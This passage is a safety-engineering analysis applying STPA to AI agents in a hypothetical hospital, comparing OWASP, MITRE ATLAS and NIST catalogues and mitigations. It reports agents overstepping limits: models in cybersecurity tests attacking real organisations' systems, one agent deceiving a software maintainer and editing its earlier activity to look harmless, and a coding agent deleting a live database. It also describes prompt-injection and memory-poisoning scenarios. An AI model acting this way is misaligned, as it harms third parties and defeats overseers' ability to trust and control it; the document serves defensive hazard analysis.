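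OWASP and MITRE have extended their catalogues to cover agents. Most of the new entries describe attacks, but agents have also done serious damage when nobody was attacking them.

### The OWASP list for agents

OWASP (2025) published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with help from more than 100 specialists. The descriptions in the table are based on the rules that *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses to match incidents to the list. The last column is an interpretation of those rules.

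| Code | Entry | What happens | Needs an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent | Yes |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions | No |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone or something abuses credentials or delegated authority | No |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a hostile or compromised component | Yes |
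| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to | No |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later decisions | Usually |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, intercepts or alters a message between agents | Yes |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond the place where it began | No |
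| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and acts on it | No |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended role | No |

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes tool misuse to ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges as well as poisoned inputs. It also describes agents that unintentionally reuse or leak credentials, so the table does not require an attacker for ASI03.

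OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the longer document behind the list, defines 17 threats (T1 to T17) and gives mitigations for each. It guides the analyst with questions about the agent, such as whether it decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* finds that the Top 10 gives little detail on how attacks unfold and is difficult to turn into controls. *Agentic AI* partly makes up for this weakness.

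### Ordinary failures with security names

Cascading failures would be familiar to a safety engineer. Suppose the hospital's agent misreads a child's weight as 21 kg instead of 12 kg and saves it to the record. A second agent calculates a dose from the saved weight, and a third checks that the dose matches the weight. The second and third agents both work correctly, so the doctor sees a draft that has passed a check and approves it. This is H-1, an approved order that is unsafe for the patient.

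OWASP's taxonomy has a similar threat, T5, called "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", although the process can happen without an attack. In OWASP's own example, one agent misclassifies a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate, and other agents act on the error.

ASI09 brings back over-reliance, which OWASP had played down in its LLM list. Under the rule Kumar and colleagues use, the entry covers the junior doctor who approves a high dose because the assistant has been right all month. But Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes the entry as attackers exploiting users' trust, so an analyst who learned the list from that guide would have no reason to consider the doctor's case.

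Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario present the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as a response to real incidents, and they name an example for six of the ten entries. Cascading failures and misplaced trust are among the four without one, perhaps because such failures rarely get a name or a security advisory. Their example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, a researchers' demonstration of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Kumar and colleagues found no record that the flaw had harmed a customer.

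Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of events involving agents and similar systems. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those events harmed a real person or organisation. No attacker triggered 34 of those 81 events (42%). The collection includes only events that became public and that the researchers found, so this percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail. The researchers also work for a company that sells security products for agents. Still, an analyst who considered only attacks could not have explained these 34 harmful events.

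Tests of agents can have the same gap. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, and found that in every one an attacker plants instructions in a tool's response.

### One event under three entries

Suppose a letter in a patient's notes contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send the notes to an outside address. The agent obeys, which is a goal hijack. It sends them with the messaging tool, which is tool misuse. It can read the notes only because it works with the doctor's access rights, so the event is also privilege abuse. All three labels describe one causal scenario, which leads to H-3, unauthorised access to patient data, so the hazard log should have one row with three tags.

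OWASP's taxonomy has the same overlap. Agent hijacking, in which an agent takes in manipulated data and acts on it, appears under both Tool Misuse (T2) and Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6).

In the registry, 451 of the 487 records fall within the scope of the OWASP list. Kumar and colleagues gave these 451 records 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and more than three quarters of them (350) have more than one code. A team that made a row for each code would more than double the length of its log.

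The exact figure depends on the method. Kumar and colleagues added many codes by applying rules to other fields in a record, and their second reviewer could see the existing labels. Independent annotators might have found less overlap.

### Agent techniques in ATLAS

In September 2025, MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, mostly about agents. Four of the additions cover discovering an agent's configuration, including which tools it has and what activates it. Attackers use these to prepare, and they change nothing in the hospital. Others cover stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and using its tools to send data out.

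The additions that alter an agent's later behaviour are the most useful for hazard analysis. One is AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has separate sub-techniques for an agent's memory and for a single conversation thread. A similar failure could plausibly happen without an attacker. A doctor trying out the agent might type "skip the allergy check, this patient isn't real", and the agent might save the instruction and apply it to the next patient, who is real. If the analyst rewrites the technique as "the agent remembers something that doesn't apply here", a team can discuss the attack and the accident together.

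In 2026, MITRE extended the ATLAS catalogue by studying incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the events to ATLAS techniques and drew the sequence of each attack. The team found some steps that were new to the catalogue and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

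This is a good way to keep a catalogue close to real events, but it only adds attackers' methods. If an OpenClaw agent deleted its owner's files after misreading a request, there would be no attack to draw and no technique to add. A measure in a hazard log that blocks a chokepoint, a step on which most attackers depend, may also do nothing about accidents, because they can lead to the same hazard without that step.

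### STPA applied to tool calls

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harm instead. Its example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail.

A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. An AI agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then e-mails the colleague about the change and mentions the appointment. Nobody attacks the agent, and it has permission for every tool call it makes.

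Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems before they happen:

1. They identify the people affected, here the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. They ask what each person values and turn it into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others want to know about changes in time, so another loss is a late notice.
3. They work out what the agent could do to cause each loss.
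4. They decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements to prevent them.

The first requirement is that notification e-mails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user authorises it. The second is that the agent promptly tells everyone else involved whenever it changes an event.

A language model may interpret requirements like these differently each time, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that ordinary software could enforce. The first rule treats an event's details, and anything derived from them, as private from anyone not attending. The second requires each change to lead directly to one e-mail to each attendee. Software outside the agent would intercept every tool call and apply one of four policies: block it, require it, allow it, or ask the user to confirm it.

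To do this, the software needs information about which data is private. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose that tools come with labels describing what they can do, how confidential their data is and how far to trust their output. The labels would be part of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Its software checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it soon found sequences in which private data ended up in an e-mail. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. The proof applies only to the model, and it assumes that every label is correct and that real software would enforce the rules. They had not yet built that software.

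The proof also covers only the requirements that the analysts thought of. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could move an important meeting or delete an event by mistake, but neither requirement prevents either mistake. They don't go through STPA's four types of unsafe control action. Considering the type "continues too long" might have led them to an agent that repeatedly moves the same meeting back and forth and sends a correct e-mail each time.

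One policy they suggest as a safeguard could create a different problem. They write that a cautious developer could block all e-mails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent probably has to list the events to find a conflict. It would then move the meeting and be unable to tell anyone, which breaks the second requirement.

### Permitted calls in the wrong order or context

An analyst using the OWASP list could file the calendar leak under ASI02, since the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely within its permissions. That category is right, but it doesn't identify which e-mail is unsafe. The analyst would still have to notice that a harmless appointment title becomes a disclosure when it reaches a colleague. The list wouldn't lead the analyst to the second requirement, because none of its ten entries is about a step that an agent leaves out.

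The same problem is more serious in the hospital. In the invented examples below, the agent has permission to make each call.

| What the agent does | Result | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels a blood thinner, then waits for a test result before it drafts the replacement | The patient has no order for either drug | Cancels too early | H-2 |
| Drafts a new painkiller and leaves the old order in place | The patient gets both | Does not cancel | H-1 |
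| Renews a five-day course of steroids each time it runs out | The patient takes steroids for weeks | Continues to renew for too long | H-1 |
| Reads psychiatric notes, then writes to an employer about sick leave | The letter reveals the diagnosis | Sends a message when it should not | H-3 |

ASI02 could be a tag for three of the four rows. It doesn't fit the painkiller row, because the harm there comes from the agent not making a cancellation. Checking the agent's permissions would reveal nothing wrong in any of the four.

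OWASP's longer document comes closer, warning that agents can chain tools in unexpected ways that bypass the controls on each one, for instance by retrieving sensitive data with one tool and including it in a response. The analyst still has to find the dangerous chains. The hospital's agent has five tools, for searching, drafting, cancelling, renewing and messaging, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of different tools. An agent with 20 tools has 380 pairs, and some dangerous chains are longer than two calls. STPA reduces the work because the analyst starts from a hazard, such as a patient without an order, and looks only for sequences that lead to it.

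The list is better at suggesting attacks that the calendar analysis missed. An analyst who read ASI01 might think of a meeting invitation with a hidden instruction to move all the user's meetings to midnight. The agent could obey without breaking either of Doshi and colleagues' rules, since it would e-mail everyone promptly and reveal nothing private. The analyst should add a requirement that limits which events the agent may move, and how far. That would also help if the agent moved an important meeting by mistake.

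### Security tests that reached real systems

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a person or an AI model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers use these exercises to measure how dangerous a model could be if an attacker used it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the company's Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and later found a fourth. The incidents involved seven runs in total.

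According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. The models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar experience in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

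AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that the agents could download tools. The misconfiguration was in the prompt, and in some runs it led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its limits. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with the right instructions.

In both sets of tests, the models had instructions to attack a simulated target, and they also attacked real targets. No outsider attacked or redirected the models.

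### Whether "Rogue Agents" covers these incidents

The name of ASI10 seems to fit, but published descriptions of the entry differ. Palo Alto Networks limits it to compromised or malicious agents that act like hostile insiders. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises it as misalignment, meaning that an agent does not reliably act as people intended. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Their example is a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Nobody is known to have compromised that agent, so the example supports the broader reading.

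The incidents only partly fit the broader reading. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had been misaligned in that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task even when this could cause harm. But it found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. The AISI case fits better, since the agent invented identities and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

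| OWASP entry | Does it describe the incidents? |
|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | No, because nobody redirected the models |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Yes, they used an open connection against systems outside the exercise |
| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | In some cases, where they used credentials they had found |
| ASI10, Rogue Agents | Only on the broader reading |
| T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviours | Yes |
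| T13, Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | No, because OWASP limits it to malicious or compromised agents |

T7 fits best. OWASP defines it as harmful or disallowed action that arises without direct malicious input, for instance because an agent misinterprets its goal. But later in the same document, OWASP says the threat occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or an AI's tendency to bypass constraints. An analyst who read only the later passage might rule out T7 if no attacker could reach the test.

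Even the right entry would have been of limited use before the incidents. It would have led a test team to ask whether the model was misaligned, but not to check the network settings. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they could reach was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September after further experiments. If the incidents had been logged by diagnosis, they would have had to move from "misconfiguration" to "rogue agent" within two months. A log organised by hazard would only have needed a new causal scenario added to its existing record, "an agent in a test can act on systems outside the test".

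### The STPA question that would have raised it

STPA's third step is to find unsafe control actions. In these tests, a good one to examine first is "the agent connects to another computer". The agent needs to connect to computers that belong to the exercise, but connecting to any other computer is unsafe. The test team also has a control action, "start the run", which is unsafe while a route to outside systems is open. Whether either action is unsafe does not depend on the agent's motives.

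The fourth step is to ask why these unsafe actions might occur. The table gives the explanations that Anthropic and AISI reported afterwards.

| Question | Explanations from the incidents |
|---|---|
| Why might the team start a run with a route open to outside systems? | Anthropic and its testing partner misunderstood each other about internet access. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough. |
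| Why might the agent treat an outside computer as part of the exercise? | The prompt ruled out internet access, and in one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real company. |
| Why might the agent continue after signs that the computer is real? | It dismissed the signs, or assumed that it had permission. |
| Why might nobody stop it in time? | Neither organisation had suitable live monitoring of the runs. |

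The second row resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which also resulted from misleading information. Experiments suggest that accurate information would have been only partly effective in preventing the incidents. Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

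UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) separately investigates why the model acted as it did. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is based on simulated replications of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results were similar, though less pronounced, for models from other companies.

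The third row of the table therefore needs at least two causal scenarios. In one, the agent doesn't know that a system is off limits, and a clear statement of scope in the prompt should help. In the other, the agent has enough information to know and continues anyway, so the team can't rely on the prompt. The likelihood of the second scenario depends on the model, so a log should name the model beside any figure for it. In Anthropic's replication of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the lower figure may not hold in a real system.

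It is easy to pick the right question after an accident. AISI knew the connection was open but did not expect an agent to use it against real people. An STPA team could have made the same mistake if it had treated the agent as test equipment. To find the hazard, the team would have had to draw the agent as a controller with its own control actions.

ATLAS and ATT&CK could help with that list of control actions, although both were written about human attackers. An analyst can replace "adversary" with "agent" in a technique's description and ask whether the agent could do the same thing during its task. For instance, several of these models used the technique of searching for passwords without any attacker directing them. This use of the catalogues is untested and would be worth the effort only for agents with broad access.

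The hospital could have a similar accident unrelated to security. Suppose the vendor tests the agent on invented patients but leaves its messaging tool connected to the live service. One of the invented telephone numbers belongs to a real person, who gets a message telling them to double their insulin dose. No entry on the OWASP list describes a test that reaches the public, but an analyst who asked when "send a message" would be unsafe could find the problem before the first test.

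## Using catalogue mitigations as safety requirements and barriers

Once the hospital knows that a test of its assistant could send a message to a stranger, it has to prevent this. The catalogues list mitigations as well as attacks, but most are too general to copy straight into the hazard log, as a busy team may do. For instance, "Limit tool permissions" does not specify which tool, which permission or how to check that the limit is in place.

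### What the catalogues offer

*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines ATLAS mitigations as security concepts and classes of technology that can prevent a technique from succeeding. A mitigation can therefore stop a technique every time and still leave the hazard in place. If the hospital blocked every hidden instruction, a pharmacist's typing error could still lead to a daily dose of methotrexate.

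The July 2026 ATLAS file lists mitigations numbered up to AML.M0036 and sorts them into policy, AI and conventional cybersecurity. Some entries describe the mitigation's limits. For example, MITRE warns that restricting the number of queries may not stop an attack that needs only a few.

For disclosure of sensitive information, Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP arranges its mitigations in tiers so that an organisation can introduce them gradually. The tiers help the hospital decide what to do first, but the hospital still has to work out how much each step would reduce the risk to patients. For misinformation, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (Citadelo, 2026) reports that OWASP recommends putting a check between the model's claim and any action based on it. The hospital already has a doctor at that point, so it needs to decide what the doctor should check the draft against.

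NIST's taxonomy gives the most detail on the limits of mitigations. Vassilev and colleagues warn that rewording a user's input before the model receives it can be expensive or make the model perform worse. They also note that attackers can target the programs that screen inputs and outputs.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) uses ATLAS and NIST standards to select and assess security controls, and advises matching the controls to the level of risk. A safety team would also have to match the controls to particular hazards.

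### Why "use guardrails" is not yet a safety requirement

MITRE's entry on guardrails, AML.M0020, covers eight kinds of control, from screening users' prompts to checking the format of an output. Some use fixed rules and others use AI models. A hospital that installed a filter for swear words could truthfully report that it used guardrails, but its assistant could still draft a prescription for amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

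The meanings of "guardrails" and "guidelines" have also changed. In 2024, Colter and colleagues described guardrails as measures within a model's structure that limit its output, and guidelines as safety controls between the user's input and the model. MITRE now describes guardrails as safety controls between users, tools and models, and guidelines as instructions to the model. The line "guidelines in place" in a log from 2024 may therefore refer to what MITRE now calls guardrails.

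GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, comes closer to writing requirements because it ties each control to something an agent can do and a way that can go wrong. For example, an agent that handles business transactions might allow an unauthorised one, and one of the controls is to have a human validate high-impact transactions. The hospital would still have to define "high-impact".

A safety requirement must be specific enough for a test to show that the system does not meet it. The following steps turn a catalogue mitigation into one:

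1. Name the hazard and the causal scenario that the measure should interrupt.
2. Assign the measure to a component or to a person with a particular role.
3. State a condition that a test could show to be false.
4. State what happens if the measure fails or gives no answer.
5. Name the evidence for the condition.

This procedure is an untested proposal, though the first step follows STPA's practice of deriving constraints from hazards.

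### Three entries for the hospital assistant

The table applies the steps to the version of the assistant with tools. All the figures are invented. H-1 is an unsafe approved order, and H-2 is a missing order for an urgent drug.

| | Input filtering | Least privilege for tools | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS entry | AML.M0020 | AML.M0026 to AML.M0028 | AML.M0029 |
| Hazard and scenario | H-1: hidden text in a letter makes the assistant ignore an allergy | H-2: the assistant misreads a letter and cancels insulin | H-1: the assistant misstates a guideline and drafts daily methotrexate |
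| Component | A filter between the store of letters and the assistant | The part of the record system that handles orders | The approval screen and the prescribing doctor |
| Testable condition | Within five seconds, the filter holds back at least 95% of test letters with hidden instructions and at most 1% of ordinary letters | The record system refuses every cancellation from the assistant's account and leaves the order unchanged | The screen shows the whole order, the allergies and the guideline; doctors catch at least 90% of errors planted in simulated drafts |
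| Response to failure | A doctor reads the letter, and the draft carries a warning that a letter is missing | The doctor receives a request to decide on the cancellation | After ten minutes without an answer, the system alerts another doctor; no order goes ahead by default |
| Evidence | Tests on letters that the filter's developers have not seen | An automatic test after every update, and a log of refused requests | Results of simulations during ordinary shifts |

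To show that the filter misses no more than 5% of letters with hidden instructions, the hospital needs to test it on about 60 such letters and find no misses. If a filter misses none of *n* test letters, its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The result applies only to letters similar to those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

The usual advice on least privilege is not strict enough. MITRE recommends that an agent acting for a user have no permission the user lacks, and Citadelo's checklist includes the same rule. But doctors can cancel insulin orders, so an assistant that follows this rule could cancel them too. MITRE also recommends granting only the permissions a task requires, which helps once the hospital has decided that cancelling orders is not part of the assistant's task.

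The record system has to enforce the limit. In its guidelines for models, MITRE suggests instructing the model to request human approval before risky actions. But in the hospital, the same model that misread the letter would have to follow that instruction, and it might not recognise the cancellation as risky. In its entry on validating inputs and outputs, AML.M0033, MITRE recommends performing the checks outside the agent.

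The log of refused requests also needs protection. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording an agent's actions, and the decisions to permit or deny them, in storage that the agent cannot modify. This is sensible even if no outsider can reach the log, because in the UK AI Security Institute's tests an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

### When a mitigation counts as a barrier

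A barrier stops a causal scenario from reaching a hazard or a loss. A mitigation can therefore be a barrier in one scenario and irrelevant in another. For instance, the filter is a barrier against hidden text in a letter but does nothing about a mistake in the guideline library.

Some useful mitigations are not barriers. Logging does not stop an error by itself, although it can form part of a barrier if it triggers an alarm that reaches a nurse in time to withhold the drug. An AI bill of materials, which lists what went into a model, can show the hospital whether a newly reported flaw affects the model, but it does not stop a wrong draft.

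Training a model to behave better makes some scenarios rarer. If the hospital measured how often the trained model misstates guidelines, that figure already includes the benefit of the training. Listing the training as a barrier as well would count that benefit twice.

Mitigation entries overlap, just as attack entries do. MITRE's entry on guardrails mentions permission checks, validation of tool calls and human approval, which each have their own entry. If a doctor approves every order, the hospital could tick both guardrails (AML.M0020) and human approval (AML.M0029), but it would have only one barrier.

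### Two filters with a shared weakness

Suppose the hospital screens letters with two filters, and each filter has probability *p* = 0.1 of missing a letter containing hidden instructions. If the filters fail independently, the probability that both miss the same letter is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 10 in every 1,000 such letters.

Now suppose that half of each filter's failures have a cause that affects both, so *b* = 0.5. The two filters might use the same language model, for example, or receive the same faulty text from a scanner. The probability that both miss a letter is then about:

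bp + ((1 − b)p)² = 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. More than 50 letters in every 1,000 get through, over five times as many as the hospital would expect if it treated the filters as independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (*b*) | Probability that both filters miss | Letters missed per 1,000 |
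|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.0181 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.0525 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |

A third filter with the same weakness would reduce the probability only from 0.0525 to 0.0501, because the shared cause would still make all three fail. A more effective addition would be ordinary software that compares each drafted drug with the patient's allergy record instead. If this check also failed one time in ten, but for unrelated reasons, the probability would fall to 0.00525. The software would have to read the allergies directly from the record, since the assistant's summary might already be wrong.

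Vassilev and colleagues note that programs that detect harmful inputs or outputs may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. They also report that combining several kinds of data, such as text and images, does not necessarily make a model harder to fool by altering only one kind. For predictive AI, MITRE recommends combining models that differ in design, training or input features, and using independent physical sensors. Filters bought from two companies would not provide this diversity if both companies had built them on the same model.

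The hospital can run both filters on the same test letters and count how many get past both, so it doesn't need to estimate *b* in advance. If it tests the filters separately and multiplies the results, it assumes the independence that it needs to check.

### Human approval and over-trust

Whether a doctor is an independent barrier depends on where the doctor's information comes from. If the assistant has ignored an allergy and also writes the patient summary on the approval screen, its error can mislead the doctor too. The screen should therefore take allergies directly from the patient's record. MITRE allows separate audit agents to help with approval, as long as a person makes the final decision, but an audit agent built on the assistant's own model could share its weaknesses.

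Over-trust, which OWASP's list for agents covers under ASI09, also weakens approval over time. Suppose doctors miss 20% of wrong drafts in the first week and 60% after a month in which the assistant has made no obvious mistakes. If every letter that passes the two filters leads to a wrong draft, and the doctors' mistakes are independent of the filters', the probability of an unsafe approval triples without any change to the software, from 0.0525 × 0.2 = 0.0105 to 0.0525 × 0.6 = 0.0315.

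These figures are invented, but Vassilev and colleagues cite research suggesting that software engineers who rely too much on AI coding assistants may produce less secure code. Doctors may behave differently, so the hospital should test its own staff with simulated drafts and repeat the test after several months of normal use.

Adding another approver may help less than expected. MITRE suggests little oversight for minor, repetitive tasks and approval by several people when the consequences are serious. But if the second doctor can see that the first has approved the draft, both may read it less carefully because each relies on the other.

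### What tests of defences show

Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evaluations found language models still highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection, despite a growing number of proposed defences. New defences often seem powerful at first, but other researchers soon show that they fail against attacks their inventors did not foresee. Developers should therefore try to break their own defences, but this takes time and many don't do it thoroughly. Different papers also test defences under different assumptions, so the hospital can't simply choose the filter with the best published score.

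That document dates from March 2025, and models have changed since, but OWASP reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 list. According to Citadelo's summary of the list, there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection.

Vassilev and colleagues also note that most defences rest on experiments rather than proofs, and that some theoretical results suggest this will be hard to change. One shows that detection by a model can't prevent every impermissible output. Another shows that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. These results do not show how easily an attacker could find such a prompt or get it into a referral letter. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before deployment, because it can rule out many attacks and make the rest harder.

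Test results belong in the hazard log with the date, the versions of the model and the filter, and the kinds of attack tried. Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, proposes running automated tests during development to measure how well a model's instructions protect it from prompt injection. The hospital's vendor could run such tests whenever it changed the instructions. They would show whether the change had weakened an existing defence, but could easily miss a new kind of attack.

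### Designing for a fooled model

In its 2026 list, OWASP advises developers to build the surrounding system so that, when someone fools the model, "nothing important breaks" (quoted by Invicti). According to Infosecurity Magazine, this means limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. Screening inputs is still worthwhile, but OWASP no longer relies on it as the main defence. Vassilev and colleagues had already suggested similar measures, such as using several models with different permissions.

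The advice resembles a system-level safety constraint in STPA. For H-1, the constraint is that every approved order must be safe for the patient. It applies however the draft went wrong, so designers can't meet it by assuming the model will resist every attack. The rules that Doshi and colleagues proposed for the calendar agent follow the same principle, because software outside the agent would enforce them.

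OWASP does not define "important", whereas STPA starts by naming the losses. OWASP is concerned with a model that someone or something has fooled, while the constraint also covers the case of the stronger syrup, where nobody has deceived the assistant.

Limits on access work better for some hazards than for others. An assistant without permission to cancel orders can't cancel insulin, even if a letter contains instructions to do so, and without a messaging tool it can't send patient notes to an outsider. But the hospital wants the assistant's drafts to reach the doctor, and a wrong dose within the normal range would pass every permission check. For H-1, the hospital therefore still needs to check the content of each draft.

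### The Agent Control Standard

To enforce such rules, software has to intercept an agent's actions before they take effect. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a common way to do this. An agent platform provides hooks, which are points where other software can inspect what the agent is doing and apply a policy. The same policy is meant to work on different platforms. For each proposed action, the policy can return one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer.

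The standard is still at an early stage. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had been donated to OWASP's AI security project. According to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, the standard is open source and no single company owns it, although one of its creators is the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity.

The project's repository, *Agent Control Standard*, describes version 0.1 as a public preview. The roadmap postpones support for denying and modifying actions in two common agent protocols until version 3, although adapters for some existing agents can already block a tool call. The design also includes a "guardian agent" that supervises the working agent. If both agents used the same language model, they might fail together, like the two filters.

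Microsoft's separate *Agent Control Specification* has the same initials, so a hazard log should give the full name. Microsoft's specification is part of the company's toolkit for governing agents. It checks whether an action complies with a policy, and other software enforces the result. Microsoft argues that such controls are scattered across prompts, application code, content filters and policy engines, with no common description of how they should work.

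Either project could give the hospital a place to enforce its requirements. The hospital would still have to write and test the rules, such as "deny any draft that conflicts with the allergy record". No known evidence yet shows that either project reduces accidents.

### Mitigations that create hazards

A filter that looks for instructions will find many in ordinary medical letters. "Stop warfarin and start heparin tonight" is an instruction to a doctor, and a patient could suffer a stroke if it arrives too late. If the filter holds back the letter and nobody reads it, the result may be H-2.

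Even an accurate filter can delay treatment more often than it stops an attack. Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 letters a month, one of which contains a hidden instruction. A filter that meets the requirement in the table could hold back about 100 ordinary letters (1%). If two of these concern an urgent drug, the filter delays two patients' treatment each month and stops at most one attack. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how soon a doctor reads the held letters.

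The hospital also has to decide what happens when a check breaks down. It could treat any error during the check as a refusal. This is a good default for messages to outside addresses, because delaying them rarely harms anyone. For an urgent order, the same default could cause H-2. In that case, the system should tell the doctor immediately that the assistant is unavailable, so that the doctor can write the order without it.

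Limits on computing can interrupt an agent halfway through a task. MITRE recommends limits on running time, retries and tool calls, together with "safe termination conditions". An assistant allowed to cancel medication orders could reach its limit between cancelling a blood thinner and drafting an order for its replacement, leaving the patient with neither drug. A safer design would keep the old order active until a doctor approved the new one.

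The hospital can find such problems by adding each mitigation to the STPA control structure and treating what it does as a control action. For example, it is unsafe for the filter to withhold a letter that contains urgent information or to release a letter too late. The same analysis applies to removing a permission. An assistant that can no longer cancel orders could leave a patient with both an old and a new painkiller. The approval screen should therefore show the two orders together and require the doctor to decide whether to stop the old one before approving the new one.
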